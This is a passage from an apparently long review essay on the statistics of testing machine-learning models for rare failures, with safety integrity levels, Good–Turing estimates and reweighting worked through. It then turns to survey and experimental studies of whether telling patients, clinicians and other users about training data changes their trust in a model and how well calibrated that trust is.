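A biased sample can still be useful for comparisons, because biases that are similar everywhere partly cancel. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended a survey they ran through Facebook, which collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States and overestimated vaccination rates. Critics had calculated that its estimate of the national rate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 20 people. But to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on one of its worst days, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people.

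*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a study of a benchmark for predicting which drugs act on which proteins. Every model did worse on the cases that the benchmark's rules had excluded, but the two trained models stayed in the same order. A quota sample may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two detectors. But a passenger also needs to know whether the better detector is safe, and that requires an accurate error rate.

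Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the formula leaves out measurement errors. In a test set, these include wrong labels. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the images, a perfect model would appear to have an error rate of 1%, which is a hundred times a target of one failure in 10,000.

### How long a test without failures has to be

Suppose that developers solve the problem of bias and can draw test cases at random from real use. They still need a great many of them. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, developers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

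n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Supporting a target of one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. If the target is a rate per hour, such as one failure in 100 million hours, it takes about 300 million hours without a failure.

Engineers classify such targets by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission that runs from SIL 1 for low-risk parts to SIL 4 for high-risk ones. The limit is per use for a part that works only occasionally and per hour for one that runs continuously. Goldman and Tsotsos list the limits below, and the test lengths follow from the rule above.

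| Level | Failures allowed per use | Failure-free uses needed | Failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take about 34 years to drive 300 million hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had covered by July 2025 would be about five million hours, a sixtieth of what is needed. The cars also ran more than one version of the software over those miles. Strictly, an update restarts the count, since the new version might fail where the old one did not.

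Good models often fail this test too. A model that fails once in 20,000 uses is twice as good as a target of one in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A model would need to be nearly 60 times as good as the target to have a 95% chance. Developers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then they need about 47,000 trials.

Trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes, but they may all show the same few streets in the same weather. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* warns that a confidence interval is of little use in a safety argument if developers cannot justify assuming that the samples are independent.

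Selection bias makes all these numbers worse. If a model fails only on hard inputs, and those appear in the test set at a tenth of their real rate, 30,000 trials without a failure support a claim of at most about one failure in 1,000 uses, rather than one in 10,000. The developers would not see the bias in their results, which would be 30,000 correct answers either way.

### The chance that the next case is new

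Some failures come from kinds of situation that no test has included. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability of meeting one:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of cases in the sample).

This works because each case in the sample can be set aside and treated as if it were the next one drawn. Its kind is new to the rest only if that kind occurred exactly once, so the share of such cases estimates how often one more case would be of a new kind. On average, the estimate is very slightly too high.

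In the earlier example of 1,000 equally rare hazards, a random sample of 50,000 encounters would miss about 607, whose combined probability is about 0.6%. Developers would expect to see about 303 of the others exactly once. Dividing 303 by 50,000 also gives about 0.6%, so they can estimate the combined probability of the missed hazards without knowing what those hazards are.

If there were only one such hazard and the sample missed it, the estimate would be zero, but the true figure would be one in 100,000. Even a difference that small matters to someone aiming for one failure in 100 million hours, so an estimate of zero also needs an upper limit.

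*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops such a limit for unseen kinds of failure. Developers like to check their results as they go and stop when the results look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit because it assumes a fixed number of tests. The new limit stays valid no matter when they stop. Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds with the help of another AI model. Drawing sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%.

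For a coding assistant, 10% may be a reasonable limit for releasing a trial version. For a part that may fail only once in 10,000 uses, the limit would have to be 1,000 times lower. Reaching it would take at least 30,000 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and more if new kinds kept turning up.

The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used recordings from wearable motion sensors to estimate how much of a system's use falls into kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Dividing the recordings only by activity, such as walking, gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of use in poorly covered kinds rose each time, although the recordings were the same. With an even finer division, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five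 examples.

Pal and colleagues again found about 95% in records of 275 hospital admissions and took this as evidence that the method works across fields. The agreement is probably weak evidence, since dividing the data into finer or coarser kinds would have changed either figure. They also estimated each kind's probability from its share of the sample, which assigns zero to unseen kinds and so tends to understate the problem.

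### Random samples and known weights

Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples are possible in some settings. For example, researchers can collect every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, these images serve as a random sample of the ones the model will process there, and the measured accuracy is sound. A new scanner could break that assumption. Applying the result to other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

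Developers of self-driving cars could similarly record everything their cameras see and draw test images from the recordings at random. That would give a fair estimate for the routes, seasons and cars in the recordings. But both they and the hospital could still miss rare failures. If a disease appears in one X-ray in 100,000, a year of images may not include it.

Developers can select some kinds of cases more often than others, as long as they know the selection rates. Kawano and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Developers can then weight each case by one divided by that chance. In the example of easy and hard inputs, each hard input would count twice, and the estimate would return to the true 3.9%. This lets developers test more foggy nights than a car would normally encounter and still estimate the overall error rate.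 *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a guideline for models built on health surveys, also recommends weighted scores when the aim is to describe a whole population. Li and colleagues extended their limit on unseen failures to uneven sampling, if developers know the ratio between real and tested frequencies and keep it below a fixed maximum.

For images that someone has already gathered from the internet, the chances of selection are unknown, and developers have to estimate them. They might sort the images into groups and weight each group by its share of real traffic, as in the formula given earlier for combining error rates across kinds. This removes the bias between groups but not within them. Imagine that half of the hard inputs show fog at dusk, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half show fog at night, where it is right 50% of the time. If three-quarters of the hard test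 images show dusk, the measured error on hard inputs is 20% instead of 30%. Even with perfect weights for easy and hard inputs, the estimate is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%,

a full percentage point too low.

Reweighting of this kind assumes that the chosen groups capture everything that affected selection, that every image had some chance of selection, and that someone knows each group's real share. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt all three for images. A photograph that nobody has uploaded can't enter a dataset collected from the internet, and no weight can make up for a group with no examples. Kawano and colleagues add that developers can't check a model of the selection process using the labelled examples alone. Weighting can also make the result less precise, because a few heavily weighted images can dominate it. Meng concludes that weighting often reduces the error but is unlikely to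 bring it down to that of a random sample.

Reweighting is still worth doing because it gives developers a better estimate. In the dusk and night example, the estimate without weights would have been about 2.0%, further from the true 3.9% than the weighted estimate. But reweighting can't support a claim that the failure rate is below a strict limit.

### Data from the field

Developers can also learn from cars or other systems already in use, which encounter real conditions as often as they actually occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) regards field monitoring as essential to practical safety, alongside improvement during development. But field data comes only after deployment, so the first users and the people around them bear the risk of failures that testing missed.

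Developers who estimate a failure rate from field data have to assume that they notice failures. A detector that overlooks an ambulance may leave no record of the error. Kawano and colleagues observe that cases often reach human reviewers because someone complained or a filter flagged them, so the reviewed cases aren't a random sample. Developers could correct this by also reviewing a random selection of ordinary cases. They also have to assume that future roads and software will resemble those in the records.

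### Estimates from coverage

Developers who can't sample the whole domain might test each known kind of situation and infer performance across the domain from the results. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes this as a way to avoid driving billions of test miles. Engineers catalogue scenarios and make sure the car handles every one. The method assumes that the catalogue contains nearly everything that could go wrong. If there are very many rare hazards, finding enough of them may be too expensive, even when the car handles every known one.

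Pal and colleagues give a formula for combining what developers know with what they don't:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on the rest,

where B is the share of real use that falls into poorly covered kinds. With B at 5% and an accuracy of 99% on the well-covered kinds, the overall accuracy lies somewhere between 94.05% and 99.05%, depending on how the model does on the rest. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 without assuming anything about the rest, developers would need B itself to be below one in 10,000.

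Coverage helps here because it limits how much the untested part can matter. But B has to come from a fair sample of real use, so the selection problem applies here too. The accuracy on well-covered kinds also has to come from typical examples of each kind. The rotated digits described earlier show the risk, since the classifier got only 21% of the supposedly covered sideways digits right.

Tests built for coverage are often not meant to measure a failure rate. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to test every situation and propose adding the test images most likely to expose defects. They tried this on two models, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks. Both scored worse on the enlarged test sets, which Sahu and Carlan count as success because the new images had revealed weaknesses. The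 lower scores do not estimate performance on the road or the railway, since the new images were chosen for being difficult.

Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that many inputs remain untested and that nothing guarantees how the model will behave on them. They propose a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs while the system is running and restricts what the model can do. Goldman and Tsotsos reply that developers also have to test the monitor, and that a car on a motorway can't switch off its vision when an image looks strange.

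Goldman and Tsotsos would rather have developers examine how a model reaches its decisions, and keep it out of safety-critical use until they understand why it makes them. This could reveal a shortcut that scores well on a biased test set, such as recognising fire stations instead of fire engines. But if developers examine the model's reasoning one image at a time, they must still choose the images, and that choice can be biased too.

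## Whether users trust a model more when told about its data

According to premise 5, users' trust changes as much as the information about coverage warrants. Researchers can measure how much trust changes without deciding how much it should. The largest measurement comes from medicine, where patients, like passengers, can rarely check a model themselves.

### Choosing between two visits about a rash

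Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults for *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where a booth photographed it and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. Each respondent read descriptions of six pairs of these hypothetical visits, for a total of 36,000 visits across the survey. For each pair, they chose the visit they would prefer, gave a short reason, and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

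The visits varied in six ways. Each description stated what the patient had heard about the training data, how well the AI performed compared with doctors, and whether a clinician was present. It also stated whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had approved the AI, and whether the Mayo Clinic, a famous medical centre, or the local hospital had certified it. Bracic and colleagues set each attribute at random, so they could estimate how much any one attribute changed the chance that someone would choose a visit, averaged over the other five.

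| Description of the visit | Compared with | Change in chance of choosing it (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representative US training data | No information on data | +11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| Disproportionately white, male and wealthy training data | No information on data | No significant change | – |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
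| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
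| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

Respondents chose between two visits, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being picked. They picked about 58% of the visits with representative data and about 46% of those with no information. One line about the data had roughly the same effect as the regulator's approval.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but this depends partly on their baseline, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would want. Moving from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added only 5.7 points, less than half the effect of saying that the data were representative. Even moving from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, only slightly more than the statement about data.

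Respondents could see the AI's performance level alongside the description of its data, so they were probably not just treating good data as a sign of high average accuracy. They may have wondered whether the accuracy would hold for people like them, or cared about fairness for its own sake. When they explained their first choice, 25.7% mentioned performance, 22.7% the clinician and about 13.5% data quality. Their trust ratings closely followed their choices.

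In this survey, "representative" meant representative of the US population. Respondents learned nothing about which rashes the training photographs showed. A dataset could match the population in race, sex and income and still contain hardly any scabies. The survey therefore measured how people react to a claim that the data represent the population, and they might react differently to a claim that the data cover every relevant kind of rash.

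Every visit also involved AI, so people who didn't want AI still had to choose a visit that used it. The screen showed only six lines, including the one about data, whereas real clinics rarely tell patients anything about a model's data. Outside a survey, many patients would probably never notice such a line.

### A warning with no measurable effect

Some descriptions contained a warning that the AI's training data were "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy". Bracic and colleagues included it because developers often use such datasets. The warning is relevant to diagnosing a rash, since accuracy can vary with skin tone. Yet respondents chose these visits about as often as visits described without any information about the data, and they trusted the diagnosis about as much.

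The survey had about 12,000 visits with each description of the data, so it was unlikely to miss a large effect. Bracic and colleagues used a very strict threshold for significance (P < 0.00025) because they tested many effects. Even at that threshold, a difference of about 2.3 points would have been significant if the estimate for the warning was as precise as the one for representative data. Any average effect of the warning was therefore probably much smaller than the 11.9 points for representative data.

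A patient who hears nothing about the data may already suspect that they are skewed, because a developer with representative data has a good reason to mention it. The warning would then only confirm the suspicion.

People may also fail to connect skewed data with wrong answers. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, found some support for this in three online experiments with 769 participants. They showed people training photographs for a prototype that recognises emotions in faces. In some versions the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones Black, and in others every face was white. Most participants noticed no bias in the data and judged the system by its performance. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, though often only when the unhappy faces were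 Black.

But those participants had to spot the pattern in the photographs themselves, while Bracic's respondents read about it in plain words. Also, people who see no link between the make-up of the data and the quality of a diagnosis should not care whether the data is representative, but Bracic's respondents did. This explanation works best if people hear "representative" as general praise, like "certified", and don't think about what unrepresentative data would do.

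Opposite reactions might also have cancelled out. The warning could reassure a wealthy white man but prompt a Black woman to go elsewhere. About 62% of respondents were white and 44.5% were men. Women and men did not differ significantly in their preferences, which counts against a split by sex. A split by race is harder to rule out. Bracic and colleagues got similar results after controlling for respondents' characteristics, but an average can stay the same even if two groups react in opposite ways. Finally, some respondents may have credited the developer for honesty, which offset their worry about the data.

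The survey results do not distinguish between these explanations because Bracic and colleagues did not ask respondents what they assumed when they had no information. Asking people to guess who was in the data would help. If most guessed that the data were skewed, the first explanation would look much stronger.

The answer matters to developers who have to report a gap in their data. If users assume the worst when they are told nothing, reporting the gap won't make them more cautious. If they don't see how the gap could lead to errors, reporting it won't make them more cautious either, and developers will have to state the consequence, for instance that the model misses more psoriasis on dark skin.

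A much smaller study did find that people trust a model less when told about problems with its data. In *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, 27 people read explanations of the training data in four scenarios, including bail decisions and speech recognition. Trust was significantly lower in the two scenarios with obvious red flags than in the two with balanced data. However, the red flags included high error rates as well as demographic imbalances, so participants may have been reacting to the errors. Nine of the 27 were machine-learning experts, who would need less help to see why an imbalance matters.

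### Quick judgements about diversity, labels and size

Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, tested whether signs of racial diversity make people trust an AI system more. In an experiment with 597 participants, they varied whether people saw signs of diversity in the training data and in the backgrounds of the people who had labelled it. They also varied whether the system performed equally well for different races and whether it invited feedback.

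Signs of diversity in either the data or the labellers triggered what Chen and Sundar call the representativeness heuristic, roughly the quick judgement that a system built from a cross-section of people will work for everyone. Participants who made this judgement expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. According to Chen's page at Elon University, they also expected it to be more accurate. Chen and Sundar could randomly assign the signs of diversity but not the judgement, so the link between the judgement and trust is only a correlation.

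Diverse labellers might label the faces more accurately, but their backgrounds don't affect which faces are in the dataset. Information about the labellers still had the same kind of effect as information about the data, which suggests that participants were responding to a general impression of diversity. Relying on such an impression might also explain part of Bracic's result, if the word "representative" creates it and a warning doesn't cause an equally strong opposite reaction.

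Other features of a dataset can also affect trust. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) varied the quality of the labels in an experiment with 430 people. Better labelling raised trust, and trust fell when participants perceived the system's performance as biased, according to Penn State. Size can matter too. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for ordinary users, participants saw a chart of the outcomes in a training set, and one was more confident because the developers seemed to "have a big pool of data to pull from". But a large dataset can still have a serious gap, as the million British photographs without fog did.

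Some participants in *EUCA* wanted to find their own case on the chart and compare it with similar ones. They were asking whether the data covered people like them, which is much closer to asking whether it was complete than asking how much of it there was.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians use the same model many times and may have to answer for its mistakes, so they have more reason than patients to ask about its data. Many say they care about the data. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, asked 129 patients and 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test nerves, muscles and the brain what would increase their trust in an AI system.

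| My trust increases if the system is | Staff | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Norwegian data | 61% | 47% |
| Trained on European data | 34% | 46% |
| Trained on data from elsewhere | 6% | 10% |
| Developed in Norway | 52% | 56% |

Respondents may prefer Norwegian data because they want a model to have learned from patients like those it will be used on. But about as many trusted a system more if it was built in Norway, which need not affect which patients are in the data. Some of the preference for Norwegian data may therefore be trust in Norwegian institutions. Only 11% of the invited patients took part, so the respondents were a self-selected group.

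Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from emergency and intensive care, and interviewed 11. One physician called AI "only as good as the data it's trained on". Another worried that colleagues would accept its advice without question, even though they didn't know how developers had trained it. But several complaints about data concerned the hospital's own records, such as unreliable vital signs, which complete training data would not prevent.

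Clinicians who already use a model tend to ask more about its output than about its training data. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays for about four years. The radiologists mostly wanted heatmaps, which highlight suspicious areas of an image, and a confidence level for each finding. They also asked how often the model misses disease or raises false alarms, which findings it handles badly, and what its developers had trained it to detect.

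Most requests for details about the training data came from the ten AI experts in the same study. One wanted developers to report which diseases the model had learned from and how balanced the data were. The difference between the experts and the radiologists may partly be due to the interview guide, since the interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps, confidence and ways to report errors. But the radiologists could also learn about the model's weaknesses without those details, because they had seen what it often got wrong. They checked those findings more carefully.

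Many experts put proof of performance ahead of details about development. Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 radiologists and AI specialists for *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The researchers count information about training data as part of transparency, but several interviewees thought evidence of medical benefit might matter more to doctors deciding whether to adopt a model. One pointed out that doctors already take advice from colleagues without knowing exactly how those colleagues reached it. In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) similarly found that, among people who design or use tools for diagnosing rare diseases, trust depended on whether someone could vouch for the tool's accuracy and whether they trusted its developers and users.

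Clinicians also want evidence from patients like their own. In *AI in breast screening mammography*, a survey of people who read screening images in the UK, respondents wanted guidance from a national body, independent studies that follow patients forward in time, and studies on nationally representative data. This last request concerns the data used to evaluate a model, not the data used to train it. The patients in Bracic's survey cared less about local evidence. Certification by the local hospital added 7.8 points and FDA approval added 11.1, although a local check is most likely to reveal that a model fails on that hospital's patients.

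### What clinicians choose

In *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, Hendrix (2020) had 91 US primary care providers weigh training data against other things they wanted, rather than just say whether it mattered. In each of 15 tasks, they chose among two hypothetical AI products for reading mammograms and a radiologist working alone. The products differed in six attributes, including the share of patients who were "well-represented" in the training data (50%, 75% or 100%). This attribute is closer to completeness than the line in Bracic's survey, because it specifies what share of patients the data represent well.

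Hendrix estimated a coefficient for each level of each attribute. The difference between two coefficients shows how much a change multiplies the odds that a typical provider will choose a product:

- Raising the share of well-represented patients from 50% to 100% added 1.16, which multiplies the odds by e^1.16, or about 3.2.
- Raising the share of cancers detected from 85% to 94% added 2.68, which multiplies the odds by about 14.6.

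Hendrix measures an attribute's importance by dividing the gap between its best and worst levels by the sum of those gaps for all six attributes. Data diversity accounted for about 12% of the total (1.16 ÷ 9.48) and cancer detection for about 28%. Providers therefore acted on their stated interest in data, but they would have accepted less diverse data for a large enough gain in detection.

Increasing the percentage from 50% to 75% had nearly the same effect as increasing it from 75% to 100%. These clinicians seem to have penalised poor data as well as rewarding good data, unlike the public in Bracic's survey. But every product came with a percentage, so the experiment cannot show how clinicians would react to a developer who disclosed nothing. The sample was also unusual, since 69 of the 91 participants joined through other people's referrals and only 6% of those invited by post responded.

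*Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which 66 radiologists weighed different features. They were more interested in a detection tool if it balanced missed cancers against false alarms and showed its marks only after they had read the image themselves.

What clinicians prefer can also differ from what they say they want. All 57 clinicians in Darla's survey rated transparency as important or very important. Yet when the researchers showed 11 interviewees mock alerts recommending a treatment, eight preferred a version that did not mention AI, and seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation. The clinicians may have wanted the medical evidence for a recommendation more than information about the software that produced it, but the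 paired alerts differed in several ways, so other features might explain these preferences.

None of the patients or clinicians in these choice experiments had to rely on a model for a real diagnosis. None of the studies tested drivers, pilots or machine operators, so the results may not carry over to those groups. Bracic's respondents made each choice from a few lines of text, while a driver can watch a car handle ordinary traffic for months. As with the Thai radiologists, that experience might soon outweigh anything the driver read about the data. A direct test would be to give some drivers a statement about the car's training data and others none, then record how long each group looks away from the road in the first week and again several months later.

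## Whether information about data makes trust more accurate

A sentence about training data can raise patients' and clinicians' trust in a model, but premise 5 also requires that they trust good models more than bad ones. Researchers can test this only if they include models of different quality, or at least compare trust in a model's right and wrong answers.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest test uses two models, one reliable and one not. Some people rate their trust in each model without any further information, and others rate it after reading a message about the models. If R is average trust in the reliable model and U is average trust in the unreliable one, the message has improved people's ability to tell them apart by

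(R − U with the message) − (R − U without it).

Suppose people who don't see the message trust the reliable model at 60 out of 100 and the unreliable one at 50. If the message raises these figures to 75 and 65, the gap is still 10 points, so the message hasn't helped people distinguish the two models. A researcher who tested only the reliable model would report that trust had risen by 15 points. A message that moved the figures to 65 and 35 would widen the gap to 30 points.

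The same method works for the answers of a single model. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's, and whether they did so more often when the AI was more likely to be right. The paper also reinterprets an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with an AI's help. In that experiment, information about the AI made people accept its advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their decisions still improved, because the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right only 51% of the time. The same increase in trust would have made their decisions worse if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

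Another measure is the distance between a person's trust and the model's performance. If a model is right 75% of the time and a user's trust is 60 out of 100, the distance is 15. Researchers can use this measure to detect that people trust every model too much, which they cannot do with the gap in trust between two models. But an attractive screen that raised trust from 60 to 75 would reduce the distance to zero, and it would raise trust just as much in a model that was right half the time, so researchers who use this measure also need models of different quality.

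### How far a certificate should move a user

Imagine a certificate which states that a model's training data is complete. How much it should affect a passenger's trust depends on how often unreliable models get one too. Suppose the passenger thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is reliable, and that 90% of reliable models and 60% of unreliable ones have certificates. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the chance that a certified model is reliable is

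(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 69%.

The certificate should therefore raise the passenger's belief by about nine percentage points. The table keeps the starting belief at 60% and the share of reliable models that have certificates at 90%, and varies the share of unreliable models that have them.

| Unreliable models with a certificate | Belief if the model has one | Belief if it does not |
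| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 27% |
| 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | 96% | 14% |

If unreliable models get certificates as often as reliable ones, a certificate should not change the passenger's confidence that the model is reliable. For a certificate to raise that confidence to 95%, no more than about 7% of unreliable models could have one. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. But shortcuts, badly chosen training settings and later software updates can make a model unreliable without changing its training data, so many unreliable models could probably pass a check of the data.

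In the 60% case, a missing certificate should lower belief by 33 points, more than three times as much as a certificate should raise it. About 78% of models would have certificates and 22% would not, so the average belief afterwards would still be 0.78 × 69% + 0.22 × 27%, or 60%. Passengers who respond correctly trust some models more and others less, but their average trust stays the same. If certificates raise average trust, either passengers were too distrustful before or they are too trusting now. Bracic and colleagues found that good news about data raised trust while bad news had no measurable effect. Such an asymmetry is a sign that trust may be inaccurate, unless people had already assumed the data was bad.

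Research on real labels has had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites two studies in which labels did not affect trust. It also cites work on a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness below which a label can raise trust in a system but above which it adds nothing. Labels that work like this would raise trust most in the worse systems, making it harder to tell good systems from bad ones.

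A single word can change how people rate AI in cars, even though it is not evidence of how well a particular car drives. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but the two groups' judgements of three specific scenarios did not differ significantly.

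### Which faults people notice

Users who look at the training data can adjust their trust only if they notice what is wrong with it. In the 2023 experiment on credible data, Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a sample of labelled faces, supposedly from the training data of a system that recognises emotions. Either all the labels were right, or half the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half the sad ones "happy". Participants rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.10 out of 7 when all were right and 1.77 when some were swapped. They also found the correctly labelled data about three points more credible.

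People are much worse at noticing patterns. In the three experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, described in the previous section, most participants missed the racial bias in the photographs. The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. It added the reverse cases (happy Black and sad white faces, or only Black faces) and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

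When the happy faces in training data are white and the sad faces are Black, a model can score well through a shortcut, treating race as a sign of emotion. Sundar told Penn State that the researchers were surprised people missed this "even when it was staring them in the face". Participants started to notice bias mainly when the system made mistakes about Black faces, by which time a real system might already have harmed someone.

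These results make sense if people check photographs one at a time. They can see a wrong label in a single photograph, but they have to compare several to see that race and emotion are correlated. If a whole kind of face is missing, none of the photographs show that it is. Passengers who browsed a car's training photographs would therefore probably not notice that fog was missing, even if they looked carefully at each one.

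Written summaries and charts may work better. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned technical documentation of datasets into questions and answers for ordinary users. These covered how developers collected the data, whom it included, its known problems and its recommended uses. They interviewed 17 people about an early version, then showed 27 others a revised version for four imaginary systems. These 27 people took part in the small study of bail decisions and speech recognition described in the previous section.

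Twelve of the 27 participants said the demographic charts gave them a clear picture of possible biases. One participant with machine-learning experience imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by an automated admissions system. If only 1% of the people in the training data were Indian, he would suspect that the system had not learned enough about applicants like him. The share of Indians in the data is a sensible thing to check when judging coverage, and he could find it on a chart in seconds.

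Median trust was 31.0 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with obvious problems, on a scale from 6 to 42. Median fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. Both differences are in the right direction, but they may not be due to the data alone. The systems for bail decisions and facial expressions always had the flawed data, while those for university admissions and speaker recognition always had the balanced data. People may be more suspicious of a computer that recommends who gets bail. Anik and Bunt also had no group that rated the systems without a description, so the size of the gap without one is unknown.

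In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), Anik and Bunt asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate their criticisms were. Two developers with equally good data could therefore leave users with different beliefs about their models by describing the data in different formats.

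### Trust in the description itself

Five of the 27 participants in *Data-Centric Explanations* said the mere presence of an explanation increased their trust. The other 22 said the effect depended on the explanation's content. One of them gave the developers credit for honesty but thought a 3.7% margin of error was unacceptable for recognising faces. A few found the explanation made them more cautious, including one who had assumed a clever algorithm prepared the data and was disappointed to learn that paid crowd workers had.

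More detail can also raise trust. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), Anik and Bunt gave 32 people either summaries or detailed descriptions of training data. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but participants preferred them, trusted the systems more, and felt they understood them better. Both versions had the same core content, according to *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), so the increase in trust was mostly a response to the amount of detail.

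This response is partly reasonable, since a vague summary can hide problems, and some participants became doubtful when they read one. But developers can describe poor data at length too. Anik and Bunt worry that readers of detailed descriptions will overestimate how well they understand a system, or pay attention only to the parts that support their first impression. They had already called for research on such side effects in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023).

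They now propose putting warning labels on the descriptions. A label might state that the description helps people judge the coverage of the data but can't confirm that any single prediction is correct. They also want descriptions to give users a next step, such as reporting a concern or asking a person to review a decision. They have not yet shown that either measure improves calibration.

Health workers who saw information about a model's training data did not trust the model more than those who saw how it worked. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave a model that predicts diabetes to 70 people with experience of caring for diabetes patients. One group of 25 saw a dashboard about the training data, with the distribution of each variable, its extreme values and an overall quality score. Another group of 27 saw which risk factors and rules most influenced the model's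 predictions. The other 18 saw both. All three groups also saw the model's accuracy and had 15 minutes to improve the model by editing the training data.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.85), and neither did scores on a test of how well they understood the system (p = 0.67). The group that saw both kinds of information was best at improving the model, with 16 of 18 people succeeding. Bhattacharya and colleagues report success rates of 59% for the data group and 40% for the other group, but these are probably swapped, since 59% matches 16 of 27 people in the other group and 40% matches 10 of 25 in the data group. Either way, the difference between those two groups was not significant.

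Everyone started with the same model, so a calibrated group had no reason to trust it more than another group did. Because the experiment didn't include a deliberately bad model, it can't show whether information about data helps people recognise one. It does suggest that such information helps people repair a model, at least when they also see how the model works.

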